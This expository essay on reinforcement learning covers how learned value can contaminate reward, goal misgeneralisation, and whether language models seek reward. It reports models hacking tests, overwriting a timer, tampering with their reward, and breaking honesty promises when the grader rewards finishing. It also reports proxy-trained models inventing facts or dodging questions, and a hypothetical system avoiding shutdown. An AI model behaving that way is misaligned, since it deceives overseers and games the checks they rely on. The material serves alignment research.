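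Sutton and Barto's textbook advises against using reward to tell an agent how to reach its goal. The theorem allows an exception, but only if a programmer deliberately writes the extra reward in the right form. OpenAI suggested letting people judge the agent's behaviour instead, and thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. But a reward learned from people's judgements can also contain value.

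### Learning a reward from people's choices

In the method that Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, people see two short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the better one. A program then looks for a reward function that would explain their choices. It assumes that a person picks the first clip with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards in the two clips. If the totals are equal, each clip has a probability of one half.

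People also judge a clip by what is likely to happen afterwards. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream for their health may not enjoy vegetables, and a program that has only the choice to learn from can't detect this. Suppose a person compares two clips of the cart leaving the corridor entrance. In one it drives to the far end, which has a value of 10, and in the other it goes back to the junction, which has a value of 8.1. Neither clip includes any points. If the person chooses according to the formula but also counts the value of the last state, they will pick the first clip 87 per cent of the time. The program can fit these choices only by making the reward for the far end 1.9 points higher than the reward for the junction.

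Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied how much harm this mistake can do. They say that a learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value if

cr̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

for some number β above 0 and at most 1. Here r is the person's true reward, V is the value of each state under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation. The constants c (which must be positive) and k allow for rescaling the learned reward or adding the same amount everywhere, neither of which changes the best policy. With β at 0.05, the learned reward is 95 per cent reward and 5 per cent value.

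### A trap with three states

They built a small example to show that even a low β can be disastrous. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. There it can stay or move on to the goal, where the reward is a large number M. From the goal it returns to the common state. The agent's task is to maximize its average reward per step over an unlimited time.

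Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. If the agent always moves on, each round averages 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1 per step, which the agent gets by staying in the intermediate state forever.

Marklund and colleagues do not discount later rewards, so they measure a state's value by how much more reward the agent can expect from it than the long-run average. The table sets the common state's value to 0 for convenience.

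| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

The intermediate state is unpleasant in itself but worth almost as much as the goal, since the goal is one move away. With β at 0.1, the learned reward there is about 1 instead of −1, and the other two rewards hardly change. An agent that keeps moving on now earns an average of (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21, by the learned reward. If it stays in the intermediate state, it earns about 1 on every step. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay, at a true reward of −1 per step. (Training does not always produce an agent that maximises its reward, but here the aim of the training is already wrong.)

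The agent stays whenever the learned reward in the intermediate state is above about 0.2, which is 1 per cent of the reward at the goal. A β of a little over 6 per cent is enough to make it stay.

The first theorem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* generalises this result within the three-state example. However small the minimum degree of conflation, an agent that maximises the learned reward gets the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof, in the paper's 2025 extended version, requires ε to be below β/3 and M to be above 9/β², which is 90,000 when β is 1 per cent. These bounds are conservative, since an M of 120 already traps the agent when ε is 1/1000.

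Conflation is "slight" when β, the weight on value, is small, but a small β can still change the reward a lot. The value of the intermediate state grows with M, so the same β adds more reward there as M rises. With M at 3 and ε still at 1/100, β would have to be about 35 per cent for the agent to stay.

The second theorem concerns how conflation arises. It assumes that people compare single moves from the same starting state and choose according to reward plus value, that data are unlimited, and that the comparisons link all the states, directly or through others. The standard method then learns the value function itself, apart from a constant, so β is 1. This happens because both clips begin in the same state, so its reward cancels. The clips then differ only in the value of the states they lead to, and the method records that difference as reward.

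According to the third theorem, a reward learned in this way always traps the agent in the three-state example if M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). When ε is 1/100, that threshold is only about 1.01, so the goal does not have to be especially attractive. When M is 20, the agent gets about 18.6 in learned reward per step by staying and 0.38 by moving on. The theorem covers only comparisons of single moves, but Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value, and to cause severe failures as well.

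### Which environments are vulnerable

They draw two conditions from the example: there must be states with high reward that the agent cannot visit often, and states with high value but below-average reward that it can visit often. The warehouse with bonuses meets both conditions, because picking up the parcel ends the run, while the cart can revisit the corridor any number of times.

Whether the agent stays in the intermediate state depends on the first condition. With a learned reward of 1 in that state and 20 at the goal, it stays only if ε is below 1/19, which means an average wait of more than 19 steps in the common state. If it could always leave the common state at once, it would earn an average of 7 per step by moving on and would have no reason to stay in the intermediate state.

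A discount factor can also keep the agent out of the trap. At γ = 0.9, staying in the intermediate state forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 by the learned reward, while moving on is worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 100 and moving on every time is worth about 41. The agent starts to prefer staying when γ reaches about 0.96. A more far-sighted agent is therefore more likely to be caught, because it gives more weight to a small reward that never stops.

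Marklund and colleagues have not proved that every environment with the two properties is this sensitive, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V. For evidence outside the example, they use agents that Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained on Atari games in 2018 with rewards learned from people.

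In one of these games, Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Reaching the top of the ladder is a useful step that the agent can repeat any number of times, but completing the level ends the game. A video of one agent shows that the learned reward is high as it climbs. The agent then stays at the top and never goes on. In another game, Private Eye, an agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and collected learned reward but no points.

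The ladder example fits the theory well, because the agent stopped at a place with high value, no reward and no limit on visits. The window example fits less clearly, because the agent sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed. This suggests that the learned reward also counted near misses as successes, which Marklund and colleagues treat as a separate error. Both examples show that the failure has happened, but the agents are from 2018, so they are a poor guide to how often current methods produce it.

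In one hypothetical example, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may feel compelled to wash their hands repeatedly. A human therapist would ask a patient to resist the urge for a minute and then, over time, for longer. If the AI's reward is learned from choices between therapy transcripts, it may include a reward for each short success. A cured patient has no more sessions, so the AI would earn more by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. In a second hypothetical example, a person wants an AI system to shut itself down, and the learned reward includes some credit for steps towards shutdown. The system could then earn more by staying on and repeating those steps. This could happen even though the person's only goal is shutdown, whereas the usual argument about shutdown is that an agent needs to keep running to achieve its other goals.

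### Separating reward from value

If the learned reward contained changes in value instead of value itself, the trap would disappear. In the three-state example, an agent that stays in the intermediate state has the same value before and after each step, so the change is 0 and its reward is still −1. For an agent that moves on, the changes cancel over each round, so its average reward remains 0.19.

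People may already give feedback in roughly this form. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Ho and colleagues in which people's feedback tended to reflect how good an action was compared with the best one available. If a program treats such feedback as ordinary reward, the agent can end up staying in states that give no reward. Knox and colleagues showed in 2024 that the optimal policies remain optimal if the learned reward is exactly the optimal advantage, which measures how far an action falls short of the best action in that state. On average, this advantage equals the TD error of a perfectly trained critic, so it is the original reward plus potential-based shaping.

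However, Knox and colleagues also found that agents did poorly in several tasks when the learned reward only approximated the optimal advantage. One likely reason is that the true advantage is never positive and is exactly 0 for every move of the best policy, so small errors can change which behavior gets the most reward. If the estimated rewards around a loop add up to +0.01, an agent that discounts future reward only slightly will repeat the loop instead of finishing the task.

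*Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), describes a more direct remedy that he and Marklund proposed in 2024. The program assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its last state, and it learns a reward function and a value function from the same choices. The two are easy to separate when both clips end in the same state, because that state's value cancels and any preference must come from the rewards along the way. Comparisons of single moves from one state are less useful for this, as the second theorem implies.

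Learning the two functions separately also lets an agent correct a person's mistakes about which states are promising. The agent can test the person's beliefs against experience if it treats them as predictions, but it has nothing to check them against once they are part of the reward. But the method depends on a correct model of how people choose, and Marklund and colleagues warn that separating means from ends perfectly may be too hard. In an environment like theirs, even a small amount of value left in the reward could do a lot of damage.

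### Rewards for single steps of reasoning

The same arithmetic applies to language models when developers reward individual steps of reasoning as well as the final answer. Suppose a second model scores each step of a solution from 0 to 1, and the total reward is the sum of the scores plus 1 for a correct answer. A correct solution with ten steps that score 0.9 each earns 9 + 1 = 10. Twenty accurate restatements of the question that also score 0.9 each earn 18 without answering it. Restating the question is like standing on the ladder because the model can do it repeatedly without lowering the score for each step.

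One fix is to reward the change in the score. This works best if the score estimates the chance that the solution will succeed. Suppose the estimate is 0.4 at the start. A restatement leaves it at 0.4 and earns nothing. If the last reward is the checker's verdict (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the final estimate, the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up. A correct solution then earns 0.6 in total and a wrong one −0.4, regardless of the number of steps.

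This is potential-based shaping with γ at 1, so the theorem's guarantee applies if its condition on the end state is met. If a developer leaves the scoring model's last estimate in the total, a wrong answer that looks convincing will receive more reward than one that looks wrong. The cancellation also has to be complete. In the PPO runs by Yuan and colleagues, λ gave later changes in the critic's predictions less weight, so a false upward drift did not cancel.

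Another solution is to use the lowest step score instead of the sum. Twenty restatements then earn 0.9, the same as one, and an extra step can never raise the reward. The developer still has to reward the correct answer, because otherwise one harmless sentence could score higher than a difficult proof.

Rewarding the lowest step score removes the incentive to repeat steps, but it can change which method earns the most reward. Suppose one method solves a problem 60 per cent of the time with a lowest step score of 0.5, while another solves it 50 per cent of the time with a lowest score of 0.9. If a correct answer adds 1 point, the first earns an average of 1.1 and the second 1.4, so training would favour the method that solves fewer problems. A developer who cares about sound reasoning may accept that, but if only the answer matters, rewarding changes in the score is safer.

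### Reasons to let value become reward

Despite these risks, people often come to pursue a means for its own sake. Rigoli holds that conditioning turns means into ends by changing the reward function itself, and suggests that this may have evolved because it simplifies decisions.

An agent can save planning effort by searching only as far as the lamp. From the junction, the lamp is one move away and the parcel is three, so with four possible moves at each step, the planner has to consider four routes instead of 64. This saving is a reason to stop the search at the lamp, but not to make the lamp a reward, because a stored value for the lamp saves just as much effort and TD learning can lower that value when the parcel disappears.

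Besides the rats that worked for a cue after their sugar water had lost its appeal, Rigoli collects evidence about learned punishments. Rats avoid pressing a lever if it turns on a cue that used to come before a shock. In a gambling task, people avoided options whose payouts appeared together with a cue for punishment. These results show that learned punishments influence choice much as learned rewards do, but stored predictions would also explain the results.

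Rigoli also proposes that people acquire ends by adopting what they see others pursue, which might make it easier to learn from others and to cooperate. A stored prediction of reward is a less obvious explanation for these ends, since the learner may never have received any reward from them.

Evolution seems to have made intermediate goals such as food and play rewarding, although they contribute only indirectly to an animal's genetic success. Marklund and colleagues mention research by Singh, Lewis and Barto on evolved reward functions, which often include intermediate goals because these speed up learning. Hunger may explain why food does not usually trap animals in a loop. A full animal finds food less rewarding until it has used up some of its reserves, much as a bicycle that has earned points for approaching the goal must lose them before it can earn them again.

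*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) gives the clearest case for a learned reward. Children learn much of their behaviour from adults' approval, and have to keep it up when the adults are not there. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner simulated this with an agent on a five-by-five grid. A caregiver gave the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square, and each step forward gave −0.045. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, and an ordinary agent trained with PPO soon stopped going to the square.

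The ordinary agent was right to stop, given the rewards that remained, because moving now brought only losses. Reward had corrected its behaviour as it should, and had removed everything the caregiver had taught. A second agent had trained a network to predict the caregiver's reward, and used the predictions as its own reward after the caregiver left. It kept going to the square as reliably as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

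The learned reward also helped the agent in new situations. Some agents trained with one obstacle on the grid and then faced five with no caregiver. Those that kept learning from their internal reward did better than those that stopped learning, and about as well as agents that still received the real reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that adopting the goals of earlier generations is a sensible strategy for agents that cannot plan far enough ahead to work out those goals themselves.

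This agent did not treat learned value as reward. Its network predicted only the immediate reward for an action, so it rewarded the agent for reaching the square and not for approaching it. But when the network was trained on a twelfth of the data, its predictions were inconsistent. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose while it reached the square less often, and it learned to go round in loops.

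In their last experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second agent reached a goal, which required the first agent to move a boulder. The agent kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real caregiver would probably give praise as soon as the agent moved the boulder. An agent that treated this praise as reward in itself would learn that moving boulders is the goal, and it could get more reward by repeatedly picking up and putting down the same boulder than by letting the other agent through.

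## What a trained agent pursues when value and reward part

A false value can reduce the reward an agent receives, and it can also change what the agent tries to do in conditions it wasn't trained in. Developers usually train an agent in one set of conditions and use it in another. They can't infer the agent's goal from the reward function, because an agent that has learned to value something that merely accompanies reward will behave perfectly as long as the two occur together.

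### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately separated learned value from reward. Goal misgeneralisation is their term for when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal. In one experiment, the agent moved through a maze containing keys and chests. It picked up keys by walking over them, and reaching a chest while holding a key opened the chest and used up the key. Only opening a chest gave reward.

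The researchers trained their agents with PPO, normally for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The researchers then put the trained agent, without further training, into mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

The agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys could never open anything. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the run trying while a chest was still closed. Langosco and colleagues describe the detours as routine but do not count them. Their graph shows much lower average reward in the test mazes than in the training mazes, but the total reward available may have differed between the two.

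A key is a conditioned reinforcer. Suppose a training maze has five keys and ten chests, and each chest gives a reward of 1. Every key eventually opens a chest, so a key is worth almost 1. In a test maze with ten keys and five chests, the sixth key is worth nothing, but the agent still fetches it. With γ at 0.999, as in these experiments, a 20-step detour lowers the discounted value of the next chest only from 1 to 0.98. The agent loses much more if the run ends before it reaches the chest.

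The cart in the empty corridor kept learning, but this agent's network stayed fixed during the test. The experiment therefore shows what the agent had learned to pursue, but not whether reward would have corrected it.

### An actor and a critic with different favourites

Langosco and colleagues also looked at what the critic had learned, using a different game, CoinRun. The player runs and jumps through a level from left to right, and reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the run. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

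To find out what the critic valued, they compared its predictions for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The predictions were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, although an actor maximizing the critic's predicted value would have stopped at the wall, where that value was highest. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

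During training, each episode ended at the wall, so the agent received no TD errors from beyond it, and nothing brought the actor and critic into agreement there. Something similar happened to the rat that still preferred jumping after it had stopped fearing the light. A correct critic might not have helped either agent, because the actor may have learned a simpler rule that produced the same moves in training. The researchers did not repeat this test with the keys and chests, so it is unclear whether the critic, the actor or both overvalued the surplus keys.

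### How many exceptions training needs

Training on a few levels that separate the coin from the end can prevent the mistake. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere in the level.

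Other tasks need more exceptions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built a new version of the keys task. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a varying share had 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents given ordinary training collected too many keys unless at least about 10 per cent of the mazes had more keys than chests. In a task where a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, it was enough for exceptions to make up 1 per cent of the training mazes.

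Key hoarding can survive training partly because it barely lowers the average score when few training mazes penalise it. Suppose the best possible score in every maze is 1, and an agent that hoards keys scores only 0.5 in mazes with few chests. If those are 1 per cent of the training mazes, hoarding lowers its average score by 0.005. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can therefore leave the habit in place. The paper's first theorem states generally that this can happen, but not that it must.

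Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried choosing the training mazes by regret, the gap between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's own. A second program searches for mazes where the regret is high. If it finds the mazes with few chests and presents only those, the loss from hoarding rises from 0.005 to 0.5. With exact regret values, the most flexible version of their method prevented the mistake in all three tasks, even when only one training maze in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

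The best possible score is rarely known exactly outside such small mazes, so the practical version estimates it from the highest score the agent has achieved in that maze. With this estimate, the most flexible method did worse than ordinary training in the keys task. When a maze has few chests, the agent seldom scores well by luck, so the estimate is too low and the maze looks unimportant. The correction fails for much the same reason as in the hot stove effect, because the agent has to find the better outcome by chance before the method can detect that it missed one. The method also assumes that the reward is right in the unusual mazes.

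### Turner: reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

The key-collecting agent received reward only for chests, but chests did not become its only goal. Alex Turner makes this point more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). He argues that reward is best understood as something that changes an agent. When reward arrives, the learning rule strengthens whatever led to it, which may not include any thought about reward.

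His example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Training strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. Suppose the robot later works out that the button causes these changes. It could press the button itself, but like Byrnes's disarmament campaigner, it would judge that plan by its present values. Those values concern rubbish, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

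Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for reward. Turner is responding to the common argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. In another experiment, which illustrates Turner's point, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so training had favoured "yellow" over "line" although both had predicted reward equally well.

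Turner accepts that an agent could come to pursue reward. If the thought "this will be rewarding" helps cause a rewarded action, training can strengthen that thought too. In 2022 he expected this motive to stay weak, because an agent would acquire other goals before it knew what reward was. He later limited the essay's argument to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world.

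Turner has since withdrawn the argument about timing, because a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (Turner, 2025), he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still does not expect it to arise spontaneously as a model's main goal.

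The same essay distinguishes two things that people call reward hacking. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended way to do the task. A model that pursued reward itself would prefer to change the reward signal, or to search for whatever input the reward model scores highest. Turner sees plenty of evidence that models do the first, but little that they do the second. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led its Claude model towards altering the model's own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

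That figure measures only tampering, and Turner concedes that a model could choose ordinary actions for the sake of reward without tampering. He also thinks a model's written reasoning doesn't settle its motive, since a sentence about getting higher reward is consistent with several motives. A reader of the essay doubted the distinction between tampering and ordinary actions, and mentioned a model that was told to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer to show zero seconds. It is hard to say whether the timer is part of the task or part of the reward.

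### Do language models follow the grader?

A more direct test is to change what a model believes about reward and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's answers, rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

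If a model simply valued finished tasks, it would break the promise equally often in both conditions. If it followed the leadership, it would break the promise more often when the leadership preferred finished tasks. The results for two stages in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, show the opposite pattern:

| Stage of o3's reinforcement learning | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
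|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers saw a similar trend in coding style when they averaged the results of 14 tests, though its strength varied. When the documents put users and developers in conflict, their influence changed comparatively little. The researchers separately compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The trained version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

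These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe a product people used. At the early stage, even the copies that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke fewer promises than before, so the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general. Comparing the two copies largely controls for this effect.

The result weakens the view that reinforcement learning gives a model only goals that happened to accompany reward, because the late model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader would reward. However, the model does not meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, which must reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over finishing the task without reward. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that cares about the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as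 avoiding changes to its goals.

A model might also develop motives close to reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that it might try to have each individual action reinforced, or to be the model that a company deploys, whatever reward it gets. Models with these different motives could behave the same way in training and differently later. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, training on more kinds of task favours reward-seeking if skill at working out what earns reward carries over well between tasks. The o3 results are compatible with this explanation, but they come from one training run and cannot confirm it.

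Ordinary training may be unable to remove a model's motive to follow the grader. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader and a model that shares the developers' intentions give the same answers and get the same reward, so no prediction error distinguishes them. More examples help only if they include cases where the grader and the developers disagree, and in those cases the reward favours the model that follows the grader.

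### Byrnes: too much correction or too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines a future agent that scores its plans with its current values and keeps adjusting those values by TD learning. Reward can influence the agent's plans only through these adjustments, so a developer has to decide how long they should continue.

If the adjustments continue indefinitely, the agent's desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. For example, if the reward depends partly on people's positive feedback, an agent that learns this well enough may find that threatening people produces more of it than helping them. Byrnes expects any reward function that people can currently write down to have flaws of this kind.

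A developer could stop adjusting the agent's desires early and let it keep learning about the world, but this is risky. The agent in the keys experiment, for example, would hoard keys forever if its desires stopped changing after the mazes with scarce keys, however well it later understood chests. The desires an agent kept would depend on the order of its experiences and perhaps on the random numbers used in training. Byrnes calls this path-dependence and considers it the smaller problem.

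The larger problem concerns desires for things like "human flourishing". These concepts are loose bundles of associations, and a new technology may fit some of them and contradict others. People can think about such a case and notice how they feel, which in effect consults their reward system again. An agent whose desires no longer respond to reward has nothing comparable to consult. One reader replied that language models already reason sensibly about strange cases, using moral intuitions they picked up from human writing. Byrnes suspects that those cases are less strange than they seem, since the internet contains a lot of science fiction.

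Machine-learning engineers often stop training early to keep a model from fitting noise in its data. Byrnes doubts that stopping early would keep an agent from learning flawed desires, because it would work only if the agent learned the intended desire first. An agent might well learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because being caught has immediate consequences.

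He finds selective correction more promising. He hypothesizes that human compassion depends on an innate system in the brain that trains a detector for other people's feelings only when somebody is physically present. When nobody is there, the detector still works but does not change. People can therefore care about an absent friend without gradually learning that harming absent friends has no unpleasant consequences. He does not claim to have a version of this that would make an artificial agent safe.

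### Herd: the critic as a handle

If learned values steer an agent, a developer might set the agent's goals by editing those values. *Human preferences as RL critic values* (Herd, 2023) suggests that what people call their values may be much the same as values in reinforcement learning, even for abstract things such as freedom. On this view, a person values freedom because the idea of it triggers a learned prediction of good things.

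Herd proposes that the developer of an agent with a similar critic prompt the agent to think about helping people, then strengthen the connections from the active concepts to the critic until the predicted value is as high as possible. The critic would then assign higher values to plans that involve helping people and would gradually train matching habits. That might be easier than rewarding good behaviour and guessing what the agent had learned from it. Herd lists problems the proposal leaves unsolved, including how to find the right concepts, which goal to choose and how to stop the values from shifting later.

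A reader objected that heroin would strongly excite most people's reward systems, yet most people do not want it, so the actor, rather than the critic, seems to store their preference. Herd answered that a person who thinks about heroin also predicts withdrawal and a ruined life, to which the critic assigns a very low value. Both agreed that the critic does not always control habits.

In CoinRun, the agent ran past the place its critic valued most, so raising the critic's value for the coin would not have changed what the trained actor did. Editing the critic affects behaviour only if the agent uses the critic to choose plans or keeps training its actor on it. Many language models have no critic after training, because methods such as GRPO don't use one and PPO uses its critic only during training.

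*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes language models trained in a maze of neutral symbols. The researchers extracted the pattern of internal activity that distinguished punished runs. Outside the maze, this pattern made the models favour words of failure and impossibility, and it resembled their representations of negative emotions. The models seem to reuse an existing estimate of how well things are going relative to their goals, and this estimate may be something else to edit. It resembles a critic's prediction, but it does not reveal what those goals are.

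Byrnes once proposed a plan much like Herd's, with limits on later learning to keep the inserted desire from fading. He has become more pessimistic about it since 2023, partly because the inserted concept would have to keep its meaning as the agent learned more.

### Does a strong conflict end itself?

One might object that an override in strong conflict with primary reward should not last, because the agent would lose so much reward that learning would soon correct it.

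This is partly right for an agent that keeps learning from its own choices. The table shows what happens when the agent has to give up different rewards to take the cue from earlier, which has a stored value of 5 and a true value of 0.5. Here γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Immediate reward given up | Visits to the cue before the agent switches | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 10.5 |
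| 2 | 10 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.1 |

If the alternative's reward is above 4.5, the agent chooses it from the start, and the cue's learned value does not override it. Below that, the reward the agent gives up does not enter the error that lowers the cue's value. It affects only how far that value must fall before the agent switches, which is less when the alternative is better. As a result, moderate conflicts between value and reward lose the agent the most reward in total.

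The argument also assumes that the agent experiences what it is missing. Turner uses cocaine as an example. Under the standard convergence theorems, an agent learns the best policy for its reward function, so if cocaine on the other side of the world gave enough reward, the agent would travel there to take it. People don't, because they have never sampled that reward and their learned values keep them from trying. An agent that did try every action at least once would probably destroy itself. An agent can therefore forgo an enormous primary reward indefinitely, either because it never thinks of pursuing it or because it deliberately avoids it to protect its goals.

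An override can also persist because the situations that would correct it are rare. The key-hoarding agents lost a lot in mazes with few chests, but a large loss in one maze out of a hundred barely changed the average that training was improving. When states share weights, training on the many ordinary mazes can also undo what the agent learns in the unusual one.

In other cases, no error corrects the learned value. The pigeons that lost food by pecking may have predicted the food correctly, and in Redish's model the drug adds to the error however high the prediction is. If value has become part of the reward function, as in Marklund and colleagues' theorems, the agent's reward is high and only its designers see a conflict. An agent whose developers have stopped its training will repeat the same override however much reward it loses.

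### Which standard is the agent's own?

All these cases count as self-defeating only by some standard, which so far has been the agent's primary reward function. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes this measure of success from the target states that a learned policy leads an agent to pursue. In the maze, success was measured by opened chests, but the agent had learned to pursue keys. Someone who takes targets to be the agent's real goals could say that it did very well in the test mazes.

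In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin gives a reason to side with the reward function. He asks which of a person's many values an artificial agent should learn to serve. He defines a person's reward function as the innate tendency to treat some things as good or bad for the purpose of learning other values. Food and some kinds of company are probably rewarding in this sense, while people learn to value books and particular friendships. These learned values depend on the life someone happens to have led, so the reward function is in one sense more fundamental.

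Butlin then asks whether a life with a lot of this reward would be good for the person living it. Such a life would probably include enough food, close relationships and little pain. If progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some researchers think, such a life would also include knowledge and skill.

He has several doubts, however. The brain produces its own reward signals, so a life of electrical brain stimulation might score highly, though few philosophers would call that a good life. If pleasure is the reward, a convincing simulation of a pleasant life would score highly too. People also seem to learn values through more than one system, as the songbirds punished with light and noise did. If those systems have different reward functions, a person has no single reward function, and a choice could be self-defeating by one and sensible by another.

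de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, tries to avoid the choice between innate reward and learned goals. Theories of reward usually give it two jobs, as the signal that updates values and as the thing the agent is trying to maximise. If innate signals do both, then science and love are only means to getting more of the signal, and the best life consists of pressing a button that produces it. If acquired goals do both, it is unclear how anybody acquires a first goal, since learning already needs something to aim at.

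He proposes that reward signals are evidence about something else, which he calls basic value. He compares them to signals from the retina. The brain uses these to estimate how far away an object is, and the estimate is about the object, not the retina. In the same way, the sweetness of a doughnut is evidence that eating it is good. Reading that it contains 600 calories is also evidence, and can make a person want it less without taking another bite.

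In the mathematical version, a hidden quantity θ (theta) fixes the basic value u of each move. The agent never observes u. It receives a signal o and can feed it into the usual TD rule in place of r. With a table of values and the other usual conditions, the values still converge on the right ones if the signal is correct on average:

E[o] = u for every move

If a meal has a basic value of 1 and the reward signal is 0 or 2 with equal chance, the errors average out. But if a sugary drink has a basic value of −1 and its taste always gives a signal of +1, the learned value goes to +1 and stays there. More experience makes the agent more consistently wrong, unless it can reason that the signal is misleading. An agent that can reason this way should not stimulate its own reward system, because that would only create false evidence.

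The proposal's weakness is that basic value is hard to identify from outside. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation, and allows that nothing in the world may correspond to it. So someone could defend almost any persistent preference as a better estimate of basic value than the reward signal. Without separate evidence about θ, we cannot use the theory to tell when that defence is wrong.

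The choice of standard changes the verdict on the same behaviour:

| Standard | Collecting surplus keys | Refusing a drug that would bring more total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Self-defeating | Self-defeating |
| Present learned goals | Successful, because training changed the goal to keys | Sensible, because the drug would change the goal |
| Basic value | Self-defeating if the reward for chests is accurate evidence | Sensible if the drug's signal is misleading evidence |

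An experiment can sometimes narrow the choice. If an agent stops fetching keys once it learns that no chests are left, it was treating keys as a means. If it understands this and keeps fetching keys, they have become a goal, or fetching them has at least become a habit. Højmark and colleagues similarly changed what a model believed about its grader. Such tests show which quantity an agent responds to, but whether that quantity should count as the agent's own standard remains a philosophical question.

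### Failing by reward and failing the designers

Developers can set this question aside for many purposes, but they need to distinguish two kinds of harm. An agent may get less reward than it could, like the cart in the empty corridor, or it may get plenty of reward by doing something its designers did not want, like the boat circling in the lagoon. In the second case, the agent's learned values can be perfectly accurate.

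*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured the second kind of harm. The researchers trained models from three families against proxy reward models and scored the results with two separate "gold" reward models, which stood in for true quality. Between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in proxy reward reflected no gain in quality, and the gold scores levelled off while the proxy scores kept rising.

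The models learned whatever their proxy rewarded, and neither proxy checked facts. One rewarded confident details, and in 97 to 100 per cent of tests, models trained on it invented details about things that do not exist. The other rewarded signs of diligence, and models trained on it avoided answering 67 to 98 per cent of factual questions. The gold scores also come from models, so they may miss some faults, but a designer clearly does not want invented facts.

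The two harms call for different remedies. More exploration, a better critic and longer training can all help an agent that fails as measured by its own reward, but they are likely to make a model that is exploiting its proxy do so more thoroughly. Stopping training early can limit that damage, but it may leave an agent like the key collector.

Occasionally an agent does poorly as measured by its reward but still does what its designers want, like the agent that kept walking to the green square after its caregiver had left.

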